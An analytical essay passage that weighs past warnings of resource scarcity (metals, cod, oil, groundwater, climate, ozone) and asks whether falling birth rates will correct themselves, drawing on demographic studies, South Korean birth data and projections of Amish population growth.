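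Both results fit a price that swings widely around a nearly level trend. An average gain of 12.8 percent over ten years is about 1.2 percent a year, and the longer bets' average gain of 15 percent over 25 years is under 0.6 percent a year. Copper cost about $1 a pound in 1980, close to $4 in 2025 money, and around $4.50 in 2025, when the world mined three times as much of it as in 1980. Ehrlich would narrowly have won a 45-year bet on copper alone, but a slight price rise while output tripled is little evidence of exhaustion.

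Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?* explains that Simon made a stronger claim than this: after a shortage, prices eventually fall below where they started. The record of these metals doesn't reliably show that, but it does support the more modest claim that shortages set off responses large enough to keep supply growing.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that neither man chose a good test, because prices reflect how scarce a resource is relative to others, not how much of it is left. A price can indeed fall for decades while a deposit shrinks, if mining gets cheaper each year. But Ehrlich had predicted hardship, and people suffer from a metal shortage only when they can't get the metal or can't afford it, which prices measure fairly well.

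### The critics and defenders of *The Limits to Growth*

Economists attacked the book as soon as it appeared. William Nordhaus of Yale published the best-known critique, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, in 1973. It concerned the prototype of the book's model, which Jay Forrester of MIT had designed. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not tested his equations against evidence. In the prototype, higher living standards led to more births, the opposite of what had happened in rich countries, and neither prices nor technical progress could relieve a shortage.

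*The Limits to Growth* did allow for some adjustment. In World3, birth rates fall as industrial output per person rises, after a delay of a generation or two. Meadows and colleagues also modelled chromium separately, including prices, better mining and substitutes. In that model, chromium lasted about 125 years, compared with 95 under the formula for exponentially growing use. But World3 itself combines all non-renewable resources into one stock, so it leaves out a large part of the adjustment, such as replacing copper with aluminium or coal with uranium.

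Researchers at the University of Sussex made a related criticism in *Models of Doom* (1973). They reran World3 with steady improvements in finding and recycling resources and in controlling pollution. Rates of one or two percent a year were enough to postpone the collapse indefinitely. The original researchers had tested mostly one-off improvements, such as a doubling of resources, which exponential growth soon outpaced. Growth always outpaces a one-off improvement eventually, but not one that continues at a similar rate. The dispute is therefore over whether technical progress will continue, and the model can't settle that because its users have to assume the answer.

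Supporters of the Sussex assumption can point to two centuries of progress, but they are still extrapolating from a past rate, as the critics of population growth did.

Defenders of the book have compared its scenarios with later data. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) found that two scenarios matched most closely. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but only one, in which pollution causes the decline, ends in collapse. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, though Herrington notes that the differences were rarely large.

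That last point greatly weakens the comparison. All the main scenarios have population, food and industry growing until about now, so several decades of growth fit nearly all of them. The 1937 depopulation forecast was almost exactly right about 1940 and far too low for every later date. Similarly, a model that has correctly shown growth during a period of growth has not yet been tested on the main question, whether it can predict the turn from growth to decline.

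Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 to bring it closer to the evidence. The new version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most variables peak higher and a few years later. The largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution does harm and the time needed to develop urban land. Their result shows that the collapse does not depend on the exact parameter values used in 1972, but it can't show that the model's structure is right, because they left that structure unchanged.

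Some of the model's dates can now be checked. According to Resilience, its curves imply that industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares the recalibrated curve for industrial output with the number of motor vehicles produced, and finds that the slump due by 2025 did not appear. Vehicles are only one part of industry, and industrial output could still peak late. But the UN expects population to grow until the 2080s, and even the much lower projection by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick has it growing until the 2050s. An early peak in world population would not by itself confirm the model, because population falls in the standard run when hunger and failing health care raise the death rate, while today's projections show it falling because people have fewer children.

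## Which warnings of scarcity came true?

Critics of long-range pessimism cite Malthus, Jevons and Ehrlich together because their forecasts were wrong. A list of failed forecasts can help explain how forecasts fail, but it can't show how often they fail, because it leaves out the warnings that came true.

Memory does some of the selecting before anyone writes a list. People still quote Ehrlich's famines half a century after they failed to arrive, whereas a warning that comes true becomes an ordinary fact, and few people remember that anyone had to predict it. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 40 come true and 60 fail, and people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will remember 30 failures and 4 successes, and conclude that warnings fail nearly nine times in ten, when the true rate is six in ten. (These numbers are invented. Nobody keeps a full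 register of warnings from which to calculate the real rate.)

A few hand-picked warnings that came true are also not enough to estimate how often such warnings are right. These cases are useful mainly for comparing the conditions in which people adjusted with those in which they didn't.

### The cod off Newfoundland

*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament, put the yearly catch of northern cod in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes. Then trawlers arrived that could find fish by sonar and freeze them on board. The catch reached 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 138,000 by 1978.

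In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and the stock began to recover. A government task force projected in 1982 that the Canadian quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but the total quota never went above 266,000. Lists of failed forecasts seldom include this one, which was too optimistic.

Small-boat fishers had complained about trawlers since the 1920s, according to *The Collapse of the Northern Cod Fishery* (Taylor, 1995). In the mid-1980s their catches were shrinking while official estimates of the cod stock stayed high. Their association commissioned a report, which suggested that government scientists were overestimating the stock by more than 100 percent. An internal government review confirmed this in 1989, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*.

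Federal scientists then advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses", and crews caught about 253,000. In 1992 Emery reported a spawning stock of between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from 1.6 million thirty years earlier. The government closed the fishery that July. Nearly 30,000 people in Newfoundland and Labrador lost their jobs, and the province's population fell by 10 percent over the next decade.

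It is still somewhat uncertain how much of the collapse overfishing caused. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested another explanation, that too few young cod had been joining six Canadian stocks. They found no sign of this, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20 percent. But Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) attributes the collapse to extreme cold as well as overfishing. It estimates that natural mortality between 1992 and 1994 peaked at a rate that would kill more than nine in ten adult cod within a year. The critics were therefore right about the stock and at least partly right about the cause.

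The fish stock has only partly recovered. After more than thirty years of restricted fishing, the spawning stock at the start of 2026 was about 542,000 tonnes, roughly a third of the old estimate for the early 1960s (the two estimates used different methods, so the comparison is loose). Officials class the stock as healthy, but their own scientists warn that its status has improved more than its size justifies, because they have lowered the thresholds for judging it.

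The government's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* limits this season's catch to 59,000 tonnes, about 7 percent of the 1968 catch. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) objected even to that limit. Fagan (2026) reported in November, in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*, that a neighbouring stock is at its lowest level on record, with no sign of recovery.

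### Hubbert's peak

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told oil engineers that American oil output would soon peak. He reasoned that output from any field or country starts at zero and must one day return to zero. The area under a curve of yearly output equals all the oil the field or country will ever produce, so an estimate of that total limited the shapes the curve could take.

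Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total, of which companies had already produced 52.5 billion. If production peaked about halfway, at 75 billion, the remaining 22.5 billion barrels would take nine years to produce at about 2.5 billion a year, putting the peak in 1965. Hubbert then added 50 billion barrels, equal to eight of the giant East Texas field, in case his estimate was too low. This moved the peak only to about 1970. The same arithmetic explains why a fivefold increase in chromium reserves added so little time in *The Limits to Growth*.

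US oil output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. By 2008 it had fallen to 1.8 billion, and Hubbert was famous. But drilling companies had learned to drill sideways through dense rock and crack it with high-pressure water, and output passed the old peak in 2018. It reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion over the year, and is expected to rise slightly in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

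Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, argues that Hubbert's method had little or no predictive value from the start. Hubbert had conceded that output might peak several times, and had shown that Illinois had two peaks, the second after prospectors began using seismographs in 1937. Yet he drew a single peak for the whole country. Deming is right that nothing in the method rules out a second peak. But anyone planning pipelines or oil imports in 1960 would have done well to believe Hubbert, and *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* credits him with foreseeing the country's growing dependence on imported oil. His U.S. forecast was good for about four decades before it failed. His forecast for the world, whose output he expected to peak around 2000, was less successful.

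Deming also complains that the geologists who expected plenty of oil were forgotten while Hubbert came to be treated as an oracle. People can therefore also remember pessimists better than optimists, at least while the pessimists seem to be right, so the forecasts they remember at a given moment may be biased in either direction.

### Water under the High Plains

The High Plains aquifer lies beneath parts of eight American states, from South Dakota to Texas. Farmers began pumping heavily from it in the middle of the twentieth century, and government hydrologists were already reporting falling water levels in Texas in the 1940s. The US Geological Survey estimated that by 2015 water levels had fallen by an average of about 16 feet since pumping began. The fall was 41 feet in Texas but less than one foot in Nebraska, where rain and rivers replace much more of the water.

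*Tapping unsustainable groundwater stores for agricultural production in the High Plains Aquifer of Kansas* (Steward et al., 2013) estimated that farmers had used 30 percent of the groundwater in the Kansas part of the aquifer by 2010 and would use another 39 percent by 2060 if trends continued. Rain replaces only about 15 percent of what they pump. Refilling the aquifer once it was emptied would take 500 to 1,300 years on average.

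Yet the same researchers thought that irrigated harvests in Kansas might keep growing until about 2040, because farmers were getting more corn from each gallon. Depletion can happen decades before the hardship people expect from it. Irrigators in part of north-western Kansas also agreed to binding limits from 2013 and cut their pumping by about a quarter, which slows the decline but doesn't refill the aquifer.

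### Projections of global warming

*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of warming published between 1970 and 2007 with temperatures up to 2017. Ten matched the observations without adjustment.

A projection of warming can fail because scientists misjudge how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases or how much gas people will release. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, the heating added to the climate. On that test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

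The best-known miss is the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988, which projected warming about 50 percent faster than what occurred. The physics was sound, and the error came largely from overestimating how much methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) people would emit.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) checked the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003, and judged 63 to 83 percent of them accurate. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its late nineteenth-century level.

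These checks cover only temperature, not the harm from warming. Forecasts of how warming will affect harvests or incomes also depend on assumptions about how people respond, as do forecasts of harm from population decline.

### The forecast that people acted on

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction about society becomes part of the situation it describes and can change the outcome. His example was Karl Marx's prediction of growing misery for the masses. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised, and their organisations helped to prevent what Marx had foreseen. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit.

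A clear modern case of such a self-defeating forecast is the warning about the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third, far more than anyone had predicted. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, and later to end it.

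Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and in the mid-2060s over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In that simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

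The forecast of severe ozone loss did not come true, but it succeeded as a warning because it was meant to prevent the loss, and governments acted on it. If forecasters were scored only by whether their predictions came true, Molina and Rowland would rank below someone whose equally sound warning governments had ignored.

Anyone whose warning fails to come true can claim that people heeded it, but without evidence that the response prevented the harm, this is only an excuse. Ehrlich's defenders can say it of the famines he predicted, although the wheat breeding that raised harvests began long before his book. The case for ozone is much stronger. Governments acted on the warning by restricting the chemicals identified as the cause, chlorine in the upper atmosphere then fell, and researchers can check the chemistry separately from the history.

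The projection that most of the ozone will disappear if CFC production grows by 3 percent a year may still be true, although it will now never be tested. Turning it into a forecast by dropping the "if" adds the claim that people will do nothing, which the treaty disproved.

### When do people adjust in time?

The table sets these cases beside copper, which Ehrlich's side included in the wager it lost to Simon.

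| Resource | Do users pay as it gets scarcer? | Substitutes | Time from cause to felt effect | Can the damage be undone? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Yes | Aluminium, glass fibre, plastic | Short | Largely, by recycling and new mines | Supply grew |
| US oil | Yes | Imports, then oil from dense rock | Decades | No, but companies found other deposits | Output fell for 38 years, then passed its old peak |
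| Northern cod | For caught fish, not for the stock | Other fish for buyers, few jobs for crews | Years, hidden by poor estimates | Partly, over decades | Collapse |
| High Plains groundwater | Mostly only the cost of pumping | Few nearby | Decades | Over centuries | Depletion continues |
| Climate | In some countries | Growing | Decades | Over centuries | Warming about as projected |
| Ozone layer | No | Replacement chemicals | Decades | Yes, over decades | Governments stopped the damage |

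Ownership matters because a high price can either relieve a scarcity or worsen it. When the price of oil rises, companies drill in places that weren't profitable before. The average American price rose from $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026, above the cost of new wells in the main Texas fields, and drilling increased. A high price for cod also gives crews a reason to catch more. Since nobody owned the fish until they were caught, a crew that held back left them for another crew, and Canada's fisheries department admitted in the early 1980s that there was no proven way to regulate such a resource. Farmers who share an aquifer face a similar problem.

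The ozone layer has no owner or price, but a treaty protected it, so neither is strictly necessary to protect a resource. The treaty worked partly because a few companies made most of the world's ozone-depleting CFCs and could sell replacements. Fossil fuels are far harder to give up because nearly every household and industry uses them, though substitutes are getting cheaper.

A forecast of scarcity can also come true for a town even if it is wrong for the world, because a substitute that works for some people may not help others. Shoppers who could no longer buy Newfoundland cod bought other fish, and world food supply barely changed. Fishing companies turned to snow crab and lobster, but thousands of families still had to leave.

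A long lag before damage appears weakens every kind of response. Prices, voters and ministers respond mostly to visible problems, and the cod quotas stayed high because the estimates made the stock look healthy. When the damage is also slow to undo, people learn of it when acting helps least. Ozone loss could easily have followed this pattern, since CFCs stay in the air for decades, but chemists worked out the mechanism before the loss was large.

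Six hand-picked cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, particularly because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, resources that nobody owns are often also badly measured. The evidence better supports a narrower point, that success in replacing metals and fuels is weak grounds for expecting the same where users don't pay for the depletion, substitutes are scarce and the damage takes generations to reverse.

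## Do birth rates correct themselves as markets for resources do?

A shortage of copper raises its price, and companies that mine more of it earn the higher price. For birth rates to correct themselves in the same way, a shortage of people would have to make children more rewarding to have or cheaper to raise. Societies do respond to falling birth rates, but it is disputed whether any response influences couples enough to bring them back to an average of about 2.1 children.

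### Who gains when people are scarce?

*Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a blog essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, points out that a labour shortage makes labour more valuable relative to capital, so workers can expect high pay and good conditions. But that pay goes to the workers, not to the parents who raised them.

Much of the remaining gain goes to strangers, through taxes and pension contributions. Suppose a child will grow up to pay $300,000 more in taxes than the government spends on them, in a country with 20 million taxpayers. If the government shares the gain evenly, the two parents get three cents between them. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones give a similar result. But the parents pay for the food and the extra bedroom, and they lose wages for the hours away from work. Those lost wages are higher when labour is scarce and pay is high.

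Parents bear most of the cost of a child and share much of the economic benefit with everyone else. This is the reverse of the cod fishery, where crews kept what they earned and shared the damage. Most people don't have children for the money, but their other reasons don't obviously get stronger as children get rarer.

A shrinking country needs fewer homes, so housing should get cheaper for young couples and make it easier for them to have children. *Why low fertility rates are a positive feedback loop*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that politics can get in the way, because older voters who own property want its price to stay high and can block new building. The post doesn't measure this effect, but it offers a reason why house prices might not adjust the way copper prices do.

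### Easterlin and the fortunes of small generations

The nearest thing to a price mechanism for births is the theory of Richard Easterlin, whose forecast of a baby boom in the 1980s failed. It runs in a cycle:

1. A small generation reaches working age and faces little competition for jobs.
2. Its members earn well compared with the standard of living they grew up with.
3. Feeling well off, they marry earlier and have more children.
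4. Those children form a large generation, which meets a crowded job market, feels poor and has fewer children.

When workers are scarce, the higher wages go directly to people who are about to become parents. This mechanism takes twenty years or more to work, and it doesn't determine the average birth rate. A country's rate could rise and fall around 1.5 children per woman as easily as around 2.1.

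American data give the theory some support. *The Impact of Relative Cohort Size on U.S. Fertility, 1913-2001* (2008) reports that changes in the relative size of generations affected fertility. But fertility made only one large swing in those years, from the low of the 1930s through the baby boom to the low of the 1970s, and Easterlin devised the theory to explain it. Results from other countries are mixed, and small studies that found no effect seem to have gone unpublished. South Korea fits the theory poorly. About a million babies were born there each year around 1970 and about 700,000 in the early 1990s, yet the smaller generation has had far fewer children per woman.

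Women's pay probably complicates the idea that higher wages will raise birth rates. When most mothers stayed at home, higher wages for young men meant more money for the household. When mothers also have jobs, higher wages make time off more expensive. The economist Diane Macunovich, who studied American women from 1968 to 2010, found that higher pay for women went with more births among those who had left education within the past five years, though less so as time passed. Among older women, it went with fewer births until the last decade, when the effect turned positive. A copper mine nearly always produces more when the price rises. But if higher wages can raise births in one decade and lower them in another, they give little reason to expect a correction or to rule one out.

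### Does development bring births back?

In 2009 the demographers Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari compared countries' total fertility rates with their scores on the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines life expectancy, education and income. They reported in *Nature* that fertility fell as countries developed, but that above a score of about 0.86, further development was associated with rising fertility. If this pattern held generally, rich countries would eventually recover from very low fertility without anyone planning it.

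Their data ended in 2005, when birth rates in rich countries were rising. Gaddy (2021), in *A decade of TFR declines*, repeated the exercise with data to 2018. In the 27 countries that had reached very high development by 2000, fertility rose by an average of 0.11 children per woman between 2000 and 2010 and then fell by 0.16 by 2018. The result depended on the year in which the data stopped:

| Data up to | Change in fertility for each 0.05 rise in the index | 95 percent range |
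|---|---|---|
| 2010 | +0.052 | −0.002 to +0.096 |
| 2018 | −0.025 | −0.070 to +0.024 |

The United States took about 23 years to achieve each 0.05 rise in the development index. So even the favourable estimate implied an increase of only a twentieth of a child per woman each generation, and that increase disappeared when eight more years of data were added. Postponement doesn't explain the later fall, because fertility also fell in 21 of the 23 countries for which Gaddy had figures adjusted for the timing of births.

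Critics had found weaknesses in the evidence before the trend turned. Gaddy cites Bongaarts and Sobotka, who found that the earlier increases became negligible after they corrected for the timing of births. Lesthaeghe and Permanyer noticed that northern and western Europe are both richer and more fertile than the south and east, but that the link between wealth and fertility disappeared within each half. Harttgen and Vollmer could not reproduce the pattern after the UN changed the formula for its Human Development Index in 2010.

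Gaddy thought the fall might be a temporary effect of the recession after 2008, but it apparently hasn't passed. IIASA reports that Marois and Lutz, using figures up to 2023, found a clear tendency worldwide for countries with a higher index to have lower fertility. Marois says the finding surprised many demographers.

### Gender equity

In *High development and fertility* (2011), Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari attributed the rise in fertility to births at older ages and to equality between men and women, so they had reason to expect recovery in some countries and not others. The demographer Peter McDonald had argued similarly in 2000 that women gained equal access to education and jobs sooner than they gained equality at home, so a working woman who had a child also did most of the housework and childcare. On this view, low fertility is a transitional stage that should end when men do their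 share.

The Nordic countries went furthest towards gender equality, and their birth rates fell steeply after 2010. Gaddy compared countries on the World Economic Forum's gender gap index and found no clear relationship between equality and the change in fertility. The Institute for Family Studies' *Are we really in a new era of the economic analysis of fertility* estimates that between 1990 and 2020, fertility fell when more women joined the workforce, in rich and poor countries alike.

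Neither test quite measures equality at home, the subject of the thesis. The gender gap index covers education, politics, health and the economy, but not how parents share childcare. McDonald would expect fewer births where more women do paid work without getting more help at home. The Nordic declines are harder to reconcile with the thesis, since fathers there do more at home than in most countries. Equality at home may still keep fertility higher than it would otherwise be, but it has not reliably made fertility rise.

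### Can governments pay for what the market does not?

If parents receive too little of the benefit of raising children, a government could pay them a larger share. But Geruso and Spears found that the policies tried so far have barely changed lifetime births. According to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*, scientists who know the data think even the most effective measures are unlikely to bring a full rebound.

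One reason may be that money isn't the main obstacle. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, argue that income and the cost of raising children explain only part of the decline. They point to "shifting priorities", as more people see good ways to live without children. A subsidy can cover the cost of childcare, but a couple who would rather not have a child would need a different reason to have one.

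South Korea is now the most interesting test. Its fertility rate fell to a low of about 0.7 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024, 0.80 in 2025 and 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. By September 2026, births had risen for 27 months in a row. According to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026), 218,896 babies were born in the first nine months of the year, 14.3 percent more than a year earlier. The fertility rate for September alone was 0.95, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026). That is close to 1, a level the UN projects only for mid-century.

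The country's statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, a larger population in its thirties and more positive attitudes towards having children. The size of the age group explains little of the change in September, when births rose by 12.2 percent from a year earlier and the fertility rate, which allows for the number of women at each age, rose by about 11.8 percent. On average, women were more likely to have a baby than a year before.

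The recent rise in South Korean births doesn't necessarily mean that women will have more babies over their lifetimes. The pandemic delayed many weddings, and births in South Korea usually follow marriage, so some of the increase must be delayed births. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) puts the average age of mothers at 33.8, which leaves few years for a second child. The Korea Times' *Childbirths rise 13.6% in May* (2026) attributes part of the increase to government efforts, but those coincided with the post-pandemic weddings, and the national figures can't separate their effects.

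Such efforts can make marriage figures misleading. In the latest figures, marriages fell by 11.7 percent in September, the second monthly fall in a row. The ministry thinks couples were putting off registration, partly because of a holiday and partly because the government had announced financial support for newlyweds starting next year. If so, the delayed marriages will inflate the figures for 2027.

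A fertility rate of 0.9 would return South Korea to about its 2019 level, which is only 43 percent of the replacement rate of 2.1. Deaths exceeded births by 4,705 in September. Extending the latest rise of 0.1 a year would bring the rate back to 2.1 by 2038, but that is no more sensible than extending the previous fall to zero.

### Will large families inherit the future?

Another proposed mechanism could raise birth rates without changes in wages, equality or policy. People from large families tend to have somewhat larger families themselves. If that continues, each generation will contain a larger share of people inclined to have many children, and average fertility will rise.

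Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this into the UN's projection model. Studies of twins and families in rich countries mostly attribute between 20 and 40 percent of the variation in family size to genes, and they used 30 percent. Their equation for a country that has completed its fertility decline is roughly:

change in fertility per generation = heritability × (size of the family the average child grows up in − average number of children per woman)

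The two averages in the brackets differ because large families contain more children. If one woman has one child and another has three, they average two children each, but three of the four children grow up in a family of three, so the average child's family has 2.5 children. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the difference exactly one child whatever the average. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per woman in each thirty-year generation. In Europe, where the rate was about 1.6 in 2015, that gives about 2.45 by 2100. Collins and Page's model gives 2.46. It also projects a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN's method of the time.

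The equation's weakness is that nothing in it stops the rise, so it is also a straight-line extrapolation, but upwards. It implies an increase of about 0.08 between 2010 and 2018, when fertility in Gaddy's 27 rich countries fell by twice that. Inherited tendencies may well have pushed births up a little during those years, but other changes outweighed them. Collins and Page say that they assume no new shocks or lifestyles that reduce births, and that such changes are quite plausible. *Correlations in fertility across generations*, by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, models small families as a lifestyle that people copy from one another. In that model, fertility eventually recovers unless new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, as many did over the past century.

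A direct reply came from Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. (Geruso and Spears are among the co-authors.) They point out that a high-fertility group grows only if enough of its children stay in it. If outsiders never join, the group shrinks whenever

share of daughters who stay × daughters per woman < 1

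For example, imagine 1,000 women, of whom 100 belong to a group that averages 1.5 surviving daughters each, or a little over three children. The other 900 average 0.7 daughters, and daughters who leave the group have small families like everyone else. The outcome depends on how many leave:

| Generation | Group, if 20% leave | All women, if 20% leave | Group, if 40% leave | All women, if 40% leave |
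|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 120 | 780 | 90 | 780 |
| 4 | 207 | 533 | 66 | 407 |
| 10 | 619 | 1,014 | 35 | 156 |

The group's fertility is well above replacement, so it multiplies by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 each generation if 20 percent leave, but by only 0.9 if 40 percent leave. It shrinks if more than one third leave. Even if only 20 percent leave, the total population falls for four generations, about 120 years, and takes ten generations to recover. So someone who expects a century of decline and someone who expects high-fertility groups to prevail eventually could both be right.

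The model shows only that continued decline is possible. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80 percent of those daughters stay in the group. Other women have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. In the long run, this population shrinks by only about 1.3 percent a generation. If 82 percent of the high-fertility group's daughters stayed, the population would eventually grow.

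Their evidence on actual groups is more persuasive. They compared how many children women born between the early 1950s and the late 1980s had by age 30. The number fell in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but lifetime births fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also dropped, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. A group can't keep the overall birth rate up if its own fertility is heading below replacement and its children are leaving the group.

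### Half of America Amish by 2250

The Amish, a Christian community in North America that limits its use of modern technology, are the strongest case against that conclusion. Their families average five or more children, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as adults, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Each mother therefore has, on average, more than two daughters who stay, so the group would still replace itself if its fertility fell by half.

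Scott Alexander's essay extends their growth to 2250. By then he has 450 million Amish, 100 million Orthodox Jews and 430 million other Americans. This is his answer to what would happen if current trends simply continued. There were 421,200 Amish in June 2026, and their number in 2250 depends on which recent growth rate the forecaster extends:

| Growth rate extended from 2026 | Time to double | Amish in 2250 |
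|---|---|---|
| The usual rule of thumb | 20 years | about 990 million |
| Average growth, 2017 to 2026 | 22 years | about 450 million |
| Growth in the last year | 28 years | about 105 million |

One year's growth is noisy, since researchers estimate Amish numbers partly from directories and newsletters. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that people often quote a doubling time without giving its source. All three rates here come from the same source, yet extending them over 224 years gives populations that differ more than ninefold.

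Extending today's American birth rates gives incompatible forecasts, depending on whether the forecaster holds the national rate or each group's rate constant. If the national fertility rate stays at about 1.6 and immigration is ignored, births fall to about a quarter of their starting number in five generations. If each group's rate stays constant instead, the country ends up with hundreds of millions of Amish. The first calculation assumes that the mix of groups never changes, which is impossible if the groups keep having different numbers of children and most of those children stay in their group.

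The Amish trend is also less steady than it looks. In *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), the economist Lyman Stone examined records from Geauga County, Ohio, where women born in the first half of the twentieth century had more than seven children each. Fertility there then fell along with the national rate, even though the Amish avoid most birth control. Stone suspects the wider economy caused this, because the Amish have moved from farming into trades such as furniture-making and sell to other Americans. A country that was half Amish would have far fewer outside customers and much less cheap farmland, so the conditions that supported the growth would disappear long before 2250. Stone concludes that an Amish takeover is unlikely.

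High-fertility groups are still the best reason to doubt that a population would shrink to nothing, because a few hundred thousand people who have enough children to replace themselves can prevent it. But they give us little reason to expect a recovery this century.

### The low-fertility trap

All the mechanisms so far are supposed to raise low birth rates. Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa (2006), in *The Low Fertility Trap Hypothesis*, proposed that some feedback works in the other direction, so that low fertility causes lower fertility. Their hypothesis has three parts:

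- Fewer births now mean fewer potential mothers later, and so fewer births again.
- Young people who grow up among small families come to want small families themselves.
- Young people's aspirations keep rising while their expected incomes fall, partly because an ageing population is expensive to support.

The shortage of mothers is ordinary population momentum, which by itself can't make families smaller. The trap depends on the other two.

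The argument about income uses Easterlin's idea but reaches the opposite result. Easterlin thought that a small generation would earn more than it expected, because employers compete for scarce workers. Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa thought it would feel poorer, because it has many old people to support. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends partly on how a country pays for its pensions. Raising payroll taxes to protect pensioners makes the trap more likely, while raising the retirement age makes Easterlin's outcome slightly more likely.

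The evidence for a low-fertility trap, in which low fertility leads to still lower fertility, is weaker than its reputation suggests. No country whose lifetime births fell below 1.9 per woman has returned to replacement, but this is as consistent with nothing pushing fertility in either direction as it is with a trap. Danish women's lifetime births stayed near 1.9 for twenty years while Japanese women's kept falling, so low fertility doesn't always lead to lower fertility. Annual rates in Czechia and Germany rose by about 0.2 births per woman between 2010 and 2018, though both have since fallen again.

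Within about fifteen years, South Korea should provide a better test of whether small families make even smaller ones normal. Its fertility has been below replacement since the mid-1980s, and most women now having babies grew up with one sibling or none, so the effect should appear there if it appears anywhere. The recent rise in births is evidence against an inescapable low-fertility trap, but only cohort fertility, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes, can settle the question. Women born in the early 1990s will not reach 45 until the late 2030s.

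## Does a shrinking population have to mean harm?

Even if birth rates stay low and the population forecast turns out to be right, a forecast of harm still depends on whether a smaller or older population makes people's lives worse. Economists who study this question argue mostly about ageing, which strains an economy within decades, and about whether a shrinking world will run short of new ideas over a century or more.

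### How old is old?

The share of people aged 65 and over in shrinking countries will rise from 17.3 percent in 2025 to 30.9 percent in 2050, according to *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2025). Forecasters usually turn such figures into the old-age dependency ratio, which wrongly treats everyone over 65 as a dependant and everyone from 15 to 64 as a worker. In 2019, 25.3 percent of Japanese people over 65 were in the labour force, as were 20.2 percent of Americans over 65, up from 11.5 percent in 1991. In Spain the figure is about 2 percent, largely because Spaniards who keep working don't get their pension.

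The choice of measure makes a big difference. In a typical shrinking country, 173 of every 1,000 people are over 65 now, and 309 would be in 2050. The other figures in this example are invented but realistic. The number aged 15 to 64 falls from 680 to 580, and 72 percent of them work. At first, 11.5 percent of older people work, which was the American rate in 1991.

| Measure | Now | 2050 | Change |
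|---|---|---|---|
| People over 65 per person aged 15 to 64 | 0.25 | 0.53 | +109% |
| People over 65 without work, per worker of any age | 0.30 | 0.60 | +101% |
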